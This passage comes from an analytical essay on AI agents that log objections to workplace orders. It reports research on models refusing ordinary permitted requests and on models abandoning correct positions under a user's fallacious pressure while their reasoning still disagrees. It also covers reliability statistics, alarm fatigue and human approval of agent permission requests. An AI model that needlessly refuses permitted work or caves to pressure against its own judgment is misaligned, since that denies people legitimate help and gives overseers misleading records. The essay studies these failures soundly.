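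The way the researchers asked for a verdict had an even larger effect. When two structured prompts posed the same dispute, the verdicts matched only 67.6% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the forum's disputes often have no clear answer, though the same is true of many workplace objections.

The form of a question can also change a model's answer. A model that says yes to "Do you approve?" should say no to "Do you oppose?" Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models on such pairs in 1.35 million trials on moral dilemmas. Every configuration showed some bias. With its reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the word "no" and whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on the paired questions, but when Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels, it favored the affirmative verdict whatever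 the question. Verdicts the models wrote in their own words matched their numerical ratings fairly well, so some of the instability comes from the yes-or-no format rather than the underlying judgment. A log in which agents tick a box marked "objection" would be more vulnerable to this instability than one in which they write a sentence.

Whether a model objects may depend most on whether someone asks it for an objection. Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, gave eight models requests for help with research, many of them involving misconduct. The models identified 91% of the most subtly worded improper requests as misconduct when asked to judge them, but refused only about a third when told to carry them out. In a separate test, turning an instruction into a question about whether the act was acceptable raised refusals from 52% to 88%. That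 comparison is a little unfair, since asking whether an act is acceptable invites a no. Still, the models could evidently have objected to many requests that they carried out.

When asked, however, the models also labeled about one in four legitimate requests as misconduct, although they refused only 2% of legitimate requests when just told to do the work. A company that adds a routine question about whether each task is proper could therefore fill an almost empty log with spurious objections.

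Ordinary paraphrasing can also change whether a model refuses. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) reports that two Claude models from 2025 behaved consistently across paraphrases of the same sensitive request 87% to 89% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 75% of the time. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) uses the term "semantic confusion" for a model rejecting one phrasing of a harmless request and accepting another. It reports that models that refuse more often do not necessarily show more semantic confusion, so a low refusal rate does not guarantee consistency.

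Extra context can increase refusals. Courts have good reason to ask about violence or sexual offenses, but *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that some small models refused more often when the prompt placed the work in a supreme court. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of French prompts about sexual content rose from 9 to 56. Qwen 3 8B refused almost nothing with or without the court context.

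Translating a prompt can remove an objection. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to complete 4,900 neutral sentences about social groups, such as sentences about what a group is known for. It refused 169 in English and none in Swahili. Most of the refusals involved race or ethnicity. The temperature was zero, so sampling explains little of the gap, but the Swahili was machine-translated and contained mistakes.

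An average over many models can hide this kind of systematic error. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models in eight languages on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. Averaged across the models, refusal rates differed between languages by at most five percentage points. Individual models had much clearer biases, but they favored different languages, so the differences largely canceled out in the average. A company that uses only one model is still exposed to that model's bias.

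Some models answer more consistently across languages than others. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9% of the political votes put to it, Claude on 93.8%, and Mistral on only 50.0%. Language sensitivity is therefore not inevitable, and each model should be tested for it.

An agent that has worked for hours also has far more text in its context than one that has just started. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful tasks with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only to about half its starting level according to the main text. GPT-5's rate stayed high throughout. The researchers suspected that something other than safety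 training was causing some of the new refusals.

Newer models show a related effect. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku did not refuse any questions containing a false assumption when the prompt was short, but refused 89.6% of them at 128,000 tokens. Sonnet 5 refused 78.8% at 512,000 tokens. An objection late in a long job may therefore result from the job's length as well as its content.

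### Objections withdrawn under pressure

The agent should withdraw its objection if the manager replies that the engineer rechecked both boilers last week, but it has no new reason to if she only tells it to stop being dramatic. Models often withdraw their objections in both situations.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user who asked questions that assumed a stereotype was true and kept defending it with a new, usually fallacious argument each time. Each conversation ended when the tested model asserted the stereotype as a general truth, or after 25 turns.

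| Model | Gave way within 5 turns | Gave way within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 62% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own score deserves some caution. Few managers would argue for 25 turns, but two of the models often gave way within five. In *FIGS* (2026), another test of how models yield to users, 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so a test that stops there would miss them.

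A model can give in without changing its assessment. For the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in between 50% and 89% of the cases they examined where the model gave in. If the boiler agent gave in this way, a log that saved only its final message would show agreement. But the manager would still have heard the warning, so the entry should include both the objection and whatever she said to get the agent to drop it.

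### Whether models can predict their own refusals

A company could ask a model in advance what it would object to, but in one test these predictions were less accurate for requests that the model refused only some of the time. Gondil tested four models on 300 sensitive requests and their paraphrases. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, and then answered the request in a fresh conversation. Overall accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 95.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On requests that a model refused inconsistently, accuracy fell to between 55.6% and 78.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.2 also gave its highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

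Jordan found a similar weakness by accident, while collecting questions that Claude Opus 5 would sometimes refuse. Only 9 of the 40 questions that Opus 5 wrote itself worked, compared with 28 of 40 from GPT-5.6 sol, which had seen examples of what Opus 5 had refused and answered. The comparison isn't quite even, because Opus 5 didn't see those examples, but it suggests that a model's past behavior is a better guide to what it will refuse than its own forecast. An inquiry that asks a model a year later whether it would have objected shouldn't put much weight on the answer.

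### What inconsistency does to a record

If ten managers each give the boiler order to an agent that objects 60% of the time, about six will have an objection on record and about four won't, although all ten made the same decision with the same notes on file. The six can't excuse themselves by pointing out that the agent might not have objected, because a valid warning doesn't become spurious just because another run would have missed it.

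The four without entries can truthfully say that the agent gave no warning, but its silence doesn't show that the order was safe. The agent may have objected on an earlier attempt that nobody saved.

If an agent objects in only some runs, a manager who dislikes the objection can resend the order until the agent complies without objecting, then keep only the final run. Larsen calculated that this would take a median of two tries for requests that a model had complied with at least once. A log has to include the abandoned attempts, or it will favor the people most determined to avoid a warning.

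Objections can also be recorded by chance. If the agent objects to a stairwell on one run in a hundred, a manager who gets that run and overrides the objection has an override on file that 99 others in her position don't. The entry looks the same as one the agent would have made on every run, which is one reason a single objection can be weak evidence.

### One worry, thousands of entries

Running many copies of a model multiplies its errors. Suppose the apartment company has 2,000 buildings, each with its own copy of the agent, and issues a new lease with an unusual but lawful clause about deposits. If the model consistently misreads the clause, all 2,000 copies object. The 2,000 log entries are together worth little more than one, because they all rest on the same misreading. A manager who settled the question once with the company's lawyers will appear to have overridden 2,000 warnings.

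Random error produces fewer objections, but they are more misleading. Suppose the company tells all 2,000 copies to put off window cleaning by a week, and each has a 1% chance of objecting. About 20 will object. A reviewer who sees objections from 20 different buildings may take them for 20 independent witnesses, because the log leaves out the roughly 1,980 copies that didn't object. Copies that read one another's notes, as the agents at Keeper did, are even less independent.

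Northern Ireland's five directions about one grant scheme were a mild version of this. A reader can sort out five letters by hand, and software could group thousands of similar objections. But the software would have to group them by cause as well as by wording, because nearly identical entries can describe separate dangers, as they would if 2,000 boilers each gave a high reading.

### Human experts disagree with themselves too

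A defender of AI objections might reply that nobody holds human experts to this standard. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) reported in the *Harvard Business Review* article *Noise* that when software developers estimated the same job on two different days, their figures differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, the correlation between the ratings was 0.61, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Human moral judgments also shift with wording and question order, and according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is unsettled whether models are any worse.

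The reply works well for random error. A model that contradicts itself on 4% to 13% of difficult disputes doesn't look obviously less consistent than those pathologists, although the measures aren't directly comparable. The reply works less well for systematic error, because two thousand copies of one model share the same quirks, while those of twenty permanent secretaries partly offset one another. Each secretary can also ask a colleague for a second opinion. One who requested a direction for one payment and let an identical one through would probably remember both decisions, and would have to explain the difference to a committee.

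An investigator can easily give a model the same file 20 times and count the objections, which would show whether a disputed entry was a fluke. This wouldn't work with an official, who would remember the first time. The test requires the exact text and model version that produced the entry, however, and providers often update a model without changing its name. Of the nine models in Jordan's study, only one had a name tied to a fixed version. An inquiry that repeats the boiler order a year later may be testing a different model.

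## How much one objection tells a reviewer

Rerunning a case can show whether one disputed objection was a fluke, but nobody will do that for every entry in a busy log. Before spending time on an entry, a reviewer would like to know how likely it is to be valid. The average for a whole log is its predictive value, the share of recorded objections that are valid. It depends on three other rates:

- Base rate: the share of all tasks that warrant an objection.
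- Detection rate: the share of those tasks to which the model objects.
- False objection rate: the share of acceptable tasks to which the model objects.

In a hypothetical example, a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a month, and 100 of those tasks warrant an objection, a base rate of 0.1%. The agents object to 90% of those 100 tasks and to 2% of the other 99,900.

| | The task warranted an objection | The task was acceptable |
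|---|---|---|
| **The agent objects** | 90 | 1,998 |
| **The agent does not object** | 10 | 97,902 |

The log gains 2,088 entries, of which 90 are valid, so any one entry has a 4.3% chance of being valid. At ten minutes each, reading them all takes 348 hours, slightly more than two full-time jobs.

In words, predictive value is the number of valid objections divided by the number of all objections. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false objection rate, then:

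predictive value = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

A model with a 90% detection rate flags nine in ten real problems, but readers can easily take this to mean that nine in ten of its objections are right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive once have it. Some physicians make the same mistake and give the 80% figure instead.

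A recorded objection with a 4.3% chance of being valid still gives a reviewer information. Before the agent responds, the chance that a given task warrants an objection is 1 in 1,000, and after an objection it is about 1 in 23. The chance rises this much because the agent is 45 times more likely to object to a bad task than to an acceptable one (90% against 2%), which turns odds of 1 to 999 into odds of 45 to 999. If the agent doesn't object, the chance falls to about 1 in 9,800, which matters less in practice because the task was probably fine anyway.

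### How a good test score can go with a noisy log

Safety tests usually contain a much larger share of bad requests than ordinary work does. Half the requests in Anthropic's September coding test were malicious. Claude Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of these and failed to help with 1.6% of the legitimate ones, which is close to the invented rates above. If every failure to help was a refusal, about 98% of its refusals were justified. At the same rates, if only one request in 1,000 were malicious, about 5% of its refusals would be justified.

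*Who Wrote This?* (2026) shows the same effect for a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If AI wrote half the essays, 95% of the flags are right. But if AI wrote 100 out of 10,000, the detector flags 95 of those and about 495 human essays, so only 16% of its flags are right.

A model's error rates also depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 5 needlessly refused 0.59% of the harmless single messages in Anthropic's general safety test but failed to help with 3.1% of the permitted coding requests. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33% of the benign prompts on RefusalBench, a public leaderboard. A company that wants to know its false objection rate has to measure it on its own tasks.

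Some summary scores give little weight to false alarms, even when these make up most of the objections in a log. RefusalBench ranks models by Youden's J, which in its standard form is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Suppose one model has rates of 97% and 3%, and another has 90% and 0.1%. The first gets the higher score, 0.94 against about 0.90. But if one task in 1,000 warrants an objection, only 3% of the first model's objections are valid, compared with 47% of the second's.

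*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a real reversal of this kind between two detectors of AI-generated images. The detector that combined several methods had a false alarm rate 9.4 times as high as the other's. If 1% of images are AI-generated, only 13% of its alerts would be correct, compared with 57% of the other's.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, points out that dividing the detection rate by the false objection rate gives a ranking that holds at any base rate. But even the top-ranked tool may not be good enough. If 1% to 2% of citations are bad, the best tool it tested raises four or five false alarms for each true one. Users need to know how many of a tool's flags are right, and published studies often leave this out. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), major studies of tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial typically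 report how well the tool ranks people, but rarely how many of its "high-risk" flags are right at the cutoff in use.

### The false objection rate a log needs

Rearranging the formula gives the highest false objection rate that is compatible with a chosen predictive value, *v*:

*f* = (*b* × *d* × (1 − *v*)) / ((1 − *b*) × *v*)

The table applies it to the invented company, keeping the base rate at 0.1% and the detection rate at 90%.

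| Predictive value | False objection rate | Spurious entries a month | Hours to read the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 2% | 1,998 | 348 |
| 50% | 0.09% | 90 | 30 |
| 70% | 0.039% | 39 | 21 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 10 | 17 |

The company would have to cut false objections by a factor of 22 for half its entries to be valid. Catching every real problem would raise the predictive value only from 4.3% to 4.8%, because it would add at most ten valid entries and leave the 1,998 spurious ones in place.

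*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) reached the same conclusion about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and has two break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 are suspicious. If a detector catches all of them and raises a false alarm on 1 harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of them, 58% of its alarms are correct. But if the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are correct, even when the detector catches every suspicious record.

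Axelsson therefore recommended comparing the number of false alarms with the number of break-ins one expects to catch, rather than with the number of harmless records. The same comparison is useful for objection records, because a false objection rate of 2%, which sounds low, can mean 22 spurious entries for every valid one.

Small tests cannot confirm that a model meets the rates in the table. If a model makes no false objections in *n* independent tasks, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Supporting a rate of 0.01% would take about 30,000 acceptable tasks with no false objections. Having none in the 610 permitted runs of Anthropic's coding test would still be compatible with a rate of 0.5%, at which the invented log's predictive value is about 15%. Those runs are also weaker evidence than 610 separate requests would be, because they repeat the same 61 requests.

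### Trading false objections for missed problems

The easiest way to reduce spurious objections is to require more evidence before the model objects, but then it misses more real problems. Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under uncertainty, describes this tradeoff. As *Beyond detection rate* explains, the theory puts the evidence in each case on a single scale. Cases with a real signal tend to score higher than cases with only noise, but the two groups' scores overlap. The observer answers yes when the score is above a cutoff called the criterion. Raising the criterion removes some false alarms, but also hits where the evidence was faint.

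If both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, the invented agents' rates of 90% and 2% mean the peaks are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. If the company raises the criterion until half the entries are valid, the log shrinks from 2,088 entries to about 104, but the detection rate falls from 90% to about 52%, so the agents miss 48 problems a month instead of 10. At a predictive value of 90%, they miss about 76.

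A separation of 3.3 is already good. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an experiment in which people inspected products with help from one of two alarm systems. The better system had a separation of 2.6, and 90% of its alarms were right when half of the products were faulty. If one product in 1,000 had been faulty and the system's error rates had stayed the same, fewer than 1% of its alarms would have been right.

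Meeting the 50% target without missing more problems would take a separation of about 4.4, so the agents would have to get better at telling bad tasks from acceptable ones. Sometimes more information is enough for that. For example, an agent that can open the folder of elevator certificates can check whether a certificate exists instead of guessing.

Anthropic's September results appear to show a shift in the criterion. The company tested four models with and without the standing instructions it gives them on Claude.ai, its consumer service. With the instructions, all four avoided helping with more of the harmful requests and refused more of the harmless ones. Opus 5's rate of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 96.34% to 98.54%, while its rate of needless refusals rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and every safe response were a refusal, the share of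 refusals that were justified would fall from about 52% to 17%. Anthropic may still be right to accept more needless refusals in a consumer product, where missing a harmful request can be much worse than refusing a harmless one.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows a shift in the other direction. It gave models the early, innocent-looking steps of a task and asked whether the task would end in something unethical. If 8% of tasks were unethical, 45% of the flags from the small model Qwen 3 8B would be right with reasoning off, and 83% with reasoning on. But turning reasoning on also raised the share of unethical cases it missed from 32% to 45%. GPT-5.4 raised no false flags and missed 31% of the unethical cases.

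A stricter criterion doesn't always miss this many real cases. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people who match a certain number of suspicious attributes. At first, requiring more matches clears innocent people while losing hardly any real targets, but beyond a certain point the system loses targets quickly. A company whose agents object to light bulbs can probably still tighten its criterion without losing many real objections.

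### Letting the reviewer sort

A confidence rating on each objection lets reviewers choose their own criterion for which ones to read, whereas a yes-or-no objection commits them to the model's. Suppose the invented agents mark 160 of their 2,088 entries as high confidence, and 72 of those are valid. Reviewers would find 80% of the valid objections by reading these 160, which would take 27 hours. The other 1,928 entries contain 18 valid ones, and finding them would take about 18 hours of reading each.

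Sorting works as long as entries marked high are valid more often than entries marked low. Calibration is a stricter standard, under which about 45% of the entries marked "45% likely to be valid" are valid. With calibrated numbers, a reviewer can estimate how many valid entries they will find in a given amount of reading, and compare entries from different models.

The model should state how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. The boiler warning was about perhaps a 5% chance of poisoning somebody, while in the objection about the tenants' newsletter, the model correctly predicted a broken promise. Sorting the log only by the chance of harm would put the newsletter objection above the boiler warning.

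Current models may not be calibrated well enough for this. In *PreAct-Bench*, most models' likelihood ratings were overconfident and bunched at the extremes, while human ratings were spread fairly evenly. The test used human ratings as the standard, so it measured agreement with human judgment rather than with how often tasks went wrong. If nearly every entry has a near-certain rating, a reviewer learns little more from the ratings than from a yes-or-no log.

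*PreAct-Bench* got better ratings by running a model several times and counting its verdicts than by asking it for a number. A company could do the same with objections, ranking those that recur in 19 of 20 runs above those that appear once. This would move random errors down the list, but if an agent misread a lease clause every time, it would look very confident in its mistaken objection.

### When an entry is worth reading

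A log can be worth reading even if most of its entries are wrong. On average, reading an entry is worthwhile if its predictive value is greater than the cost of reading it divided by the benefit of catching a valid objection. If reading an entry costs $20 and catching a valid objection saves $5,000 (both figures are invented), the predictive value must be above 0.4%, or 1 in 250.

The share of valid objections in the invented log is well above this threshold. Reading all 2,088 entries costs $41,760 and catches 90 valid objections worth $450,000. Even the boiler agent's log would just pass, at 0.5%, if one of its 201 entries were valid, and a carbon monoxide warning is surely worth more than $5,000.

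Biologists use the same rule to explain why bodies overreact. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) considers an animal that hears what might be a lion. If fleeing burns 100 calories and being caught does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. At that threshold, fleeing is sensible even though 99 of every 100 escapes are false alarms.

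Some logs would fall below the threshold, though. The models that Meguimtsop and Acuna asked to judge research requests caught 91% of the subtlest misconduct but wrongly flagged about a quarter of legitimate requests. If those rates applied to work in which one task in 1,000 warranted an objection, the predictive value of an objection would be 0.36%, just under the threshold.

Reviewers can also act on an objection without reading it closely, for example by having the system halt any task that draws one. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two probability thresholds for a similar choice, that of a doctor who suspects a disease. The doctor should do nothing if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without further tests if it is above the upper one, and test first if it is in between. Reading an objection corresponds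 to testing. If wrongly halting an acceptable task costs $200 and reading always reveals the truth for $20, the company should skip objections with less than a 0.4% chance of being valid, read those with up to a 90% chance, and halt the task automatically above that.

These calculations include only the benefit of preventing harm, so they apply to supervisors who read an entry in time to act on it. They also assume that the supervisor recognizes every valid objection. If she recognizes only half of them, the benefit of reading halves and the threshold doubles to 0.8%. Experiments are needed to measure how well people recognize valid objections after reading hundreds of false warnings. Whether someone is to blame for skipping an entry is a separate question from whether reading it would have been worthwhile.

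### Where the threshold can mislead

The threshold is calculated as if a company could always buy more reading time at $20 an entry. On that assumption, the invented log would be worth reading until the agents were objecting to 22% of acceptable tasks, when it would take 3,750 hours a month to read 22,500 entries. A supervisor with 100 hours can read 600 entries. If she picks them at random from the original 2,088, she will find about 26 of the 90 valid ones. Each bad entry she reads takes time she could have spent on a better one, so each new spurious entry makes the rest of the log a little less useful.

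Rare disasters are a harder problem. The $5,000 is an average, and the 90 valid objections might consist of 89 worth $500 each and one worth $405,500. The supervisor who reads 600 entries at random has about a 71% chance of missing that one. She could give priority to any entry that mentions a disaster, but then the arithmetic wouldn't help her much. If the possible loss is $10 million, it is worth spending $20 to read an entry even if its chance of being valid is only 1 in 500,000. Nobody can estimate a chance that small from a few years of logs, and a model that routinely mentions deaths or lawsuits would have all its objections read first. It seems better to make the model cite evidence for a claim of disaster, as the boiler agent did, than to rank entries by the size of the loss they describe.

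The base rate is also unknown for most kinds of work. The invented agents' predictive value would be 31% if one task in 100 warranted an objection, but only 0.45% if one in 10,000 did, which would barely justify reading the objections. Axelsson admitted that the base rates in the network example were subjective, and *HALLMARK* found only rough figures for fabricated citations. In one count, 53 of 4,841 papers at a large AI conference contained them, but the calculation requires the share of individual references that are fabricated, which is much lower.

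A company can estimate predictive value without knowing the base rate by having someone competent judge 200 randomly chosen entries. In the invented log, that takes about 33 hours and should turn up roughly nine valid objections. Missed problems are much harder to count, because only 10 of the 97,912 tasks without an objection deserved one. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of those tasks would most likely find nothing, and the company would still have little idea how many problems its log misses.

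A reviewer who applies the threshold to each entry separately can also miss problems that are visible only across many entries. Suppose agents in several buildings each raise a weak objection to invoices from the same contractor. With the invented rates, one objection raises the chance of a real problem to 4.3%. A second, independent objection multiplies the odds by 45 again, which raises the chance to 67%, and a third raises it to about 99%. But if all three agents are copies of one model that misreads the contractor's invoice format, the chance stays near 4.3% even after the second and third objections.

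A reviewer could also wait for a second entry before acting on a weak one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes network security policies based on waiting times, because acting on every signal is too expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless. Waiting could work for a suspicious invoice, but the reviewer had to judge the boiler agent's warning on its own, because the tenant might have been in hospital before a second one arrived.

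## How people respond to warnings that are often false

The calculations so far assume that the supervisor reads the 2,000th entry as carefully as the first, but the manager in the boiler case had stopped reading by October. After repeated false alarms, people respond to later alarms slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

She could have stopped for two reasons. She may have discounted the agent's objections, because 200 groundless ones were good evidence that the next would be groundless too. Or she may have been fatigued, still opening the entries but clicking past them without taking in the words. Discounting is a judgment about the source and can be correct, while fatigue is a loss of attention that makes a reader worse at noticing both good and bad warnings.

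A manager who expects little from the agent but still skims its objections should stop at the words "carbon monoxide" in the boiler entry, while a fatigued manager may read straight past them. A few days off should also reduce fatigue, but shouldn't improve a low opinion of the agent. In practice the two overlap, since someone who expects an entry to be worthless has little reason to read it closely.

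### Experiments with unreliable alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

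Matching is an odd strategy if nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. When 25% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 25% makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time but would miss every real emergency. In the invented log, 90 of the 2,088 entries (4.3%) are valid. A supervisor who matched would read about 90 entries at random and find about four of the valid ones.

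People go to extremes more often in some settings. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with a total of 256 students. In a simulated chemical plant, the students ordered supplies using mental arithmetic while a red or green light indicated the quality of each passing container. They had five seconds to send a container for rework or let it through. Depending on the group, between 10% and 90% of the red lights were correct, and the students knew their own group's figure.

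In the first experiment, the students had no way of checking a red light. Of the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. The 16 who ignored their alarms were probably responding to the scoring rather than being tired or careless. The experiment penalized a missed fault and a needless rework equally, so when most alarms were false, ignoring them all earned the most points. Ignoring them also left more time for the arithmetic. This is almost purely discounting, although in a real plant a missed fault might do far more harm than a needless rework.

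The second experiment let students open an image that showed a container's true condition. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on the other task. This time no student ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Students checked most of them even when nine in ten were false, and the group with the least reliable alarms made the right decision on 98% of them. The group whose alarms were 70% correct was right on only 82%, because its students more often trusted an alarm without checking. But checking took time away from the other task, and students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

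Manzey and colleagues then made checking harder, so that it took about 14 seconds, but this changed little. Giving students a third task had more effect. With this extra task, when only 10% of alarms were true, three of the 12 students went back to ignoring more than 90% of them. This suggests that the boiler manager's workload may have mattered more than the few extra seconds she would have needed to open the engineer's notes.

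### The 70% figure

The best-known estimate, from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon, is that a warning system must be about 70% reliable before people do better with it than without it. According to Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), Wickens and Dixon collected 35 results from 20 studies that compared people using a diagnostic aid with people doing the same task unaided. Aids that were more than about 70% reliable improved performance, and less reliable aids made it worse.

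This figure would be a poor target for objection records, because reliability here means the share of all the aid's verdicts that are right, including its silences. By that measure the invented agents are 98% reliable, since they are right about 97,992 of 100,000 tasks, yet only 4.3% of their objections are valid. An agent that never objected would be 99.9% reliable. The figure makes more sense in a laboratory, where, as Schuler notes, experimenters make hazards much more common than in real life.

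Even in the laboratory it is a rough guide. Reliability explained only 41% of the variation in the results, and the analysis didn't account for whether people could check the aid's advice. It also measured how well people performed, not whether they paid attention. A bad aid can do harm because people keep listening to it. In Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students inspecting simulated products kept responding until the end of the experiment to warnings that carried no useful information. A manager who keeps an unnecessary appointment every time the agent objects has the same problem.

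Schuler found another 70% figure in a separate analysis of 22 studies. As the share of true alarms rose, people followed more alarms without checking and checked fewer. The two rates were equal when about 70% of alarms were true, though this figure is approximate because only three of the articles reported how often people checked. If something similar holds for objections, 70% is closer to the point where readers stop checking them than to the point where they stop reading them, and the invented log is far from having readers stop checking.

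### Trusting the silence

A warning system also affects people when it gives no warning. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not acting when it doesn't. A manager complies if she keeps the two boiler appointments after the agent objects. She relies on the agent if she postpones an elevator inspection without looking at the file because the agent raised no objection.

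One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed problems to reduce reliance. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues fit this pattern. Students with access to the images almost never checked a green light when it was right 98% of the time, but they checked about 40% of green lights when it was right 93% of the time. Other results fit less well. Schuler describes a 2007 study by Dixon and colleagues in which an aid that was 60% reliable and made only false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People using it also did worse on their other task than people with no aid.

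The students in the chemical plant learned how often a green light was wrong because they practiced with feedback and then saw the true figures. A manager sees her agent's spurious objections every day, but she hears about a problem it missed only if something goes wrong, possibly months later. She could stop reading the objections and still trust the agent too much when it doesn't object. Objections to minor problems like late light bulbs may even make its silence more reassuring, because a system that flags them seems unlikely to miss something serious.

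### Flashing lights and written objections

Reading a log of objections differs from these tasks in ways that have opposing effects. A red light looks the same whether or not anything is wrong, so a student who couldn't check had no basis for responding to one and ignoring another. A written objection gives a reason, so anyone who reads "the stairwell will look shabby" and "two boilers gave high carbon monoxide readings" can tell which to deal with first, even if the agent is usually wrong. This should make people less likely to dismiss every objection, provided they read far enough to reach the reason.

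Other differences make it harder to respond well to a written objection than to an alarm. An objection takes longer to read than a warning light, and judging it may require knowledge of boilers or leases. Even the least reliable alarms in the chemical plant were right 10% of the time, more than twice as often as the objections in the invented log. Unlike a light about a container, an objection is also a criticism of the manager's own instruction. Some people will resent that, particularly after the agent has been wrong 200 times. The experiments support the general claim that people adjust to unreliable warnings and that checking changes how they adjust, but they don't justify applying the same percentages to written objections.

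### Approving an agent's requests

The closest current evidence comes from programmers supervising Claude Code, which used to ask permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting in which a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the approval rate was 97% by August.

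Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off the permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

None of this proves that users were fatigued, because most of the requests were probably fine. If one in 1,000 asked for something dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of them. On that assumption, users who approved 97% were rejecting many harmless requests. To tell a careful user with a well-behaved agent from a careless user with a dangerous one, we would need to know which requests should have been rejected, not just the approval rate.

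Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no damage. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, whereas the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

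So the testers' high approval rate wasn't due to the requests being acceptable. Time on the task also seems to matter, since testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue would produce such a drop, and so would discounting, because 50 harmless requests in a row are a reason to expect another. Careless testers may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth request, because people who approve without reading go faster. But a tester who discounted the requests and still read them should have noticed a clearly dangerous command, so most testers probably weren't reading, or didn't understand or care about what they read.

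The early figure is at least as striking, since about 83% of testers missed the command before they had much time to tire. They may have brought the habit from their ordinary work. They were working in a test environment, where they would not have had to deal with a deleted database, and programmers might take more care with their own code. Anthropic was also arguing for its classifier, and a low score for human reviewers supported that argument.

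The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This rate isn't directly comparable with the rate for permission requests, because people often reject a plan when they want something different rather than because they have spotted a danger. Still, it is evidence against the idea that people who work with an agent all day become unable to disagree with it. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can argue with, while a permission request may show only a line of code.

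A permission request also differs from an objection because it appears whenever a command belongs to a certain category, whether or not anything is wrong. An agent that objects only when it has found a problem should get more attention. After the boiler agent's 200 spurious objections, the manager would have learned to treat its objections much as programmers treat permission requests.

A company could run a version of Anthropic's test on its own log by planting valid objections with serious but fictional facts at the start of a supervisor's shift, at the end, and after a week's leave. If she catches them when rested and misses them when tired, the problem is fatigue. Rest won't help if she misses them at every point, because she has probably stopped taking the agent's objections seriously.

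### Drug alerts in hospitals

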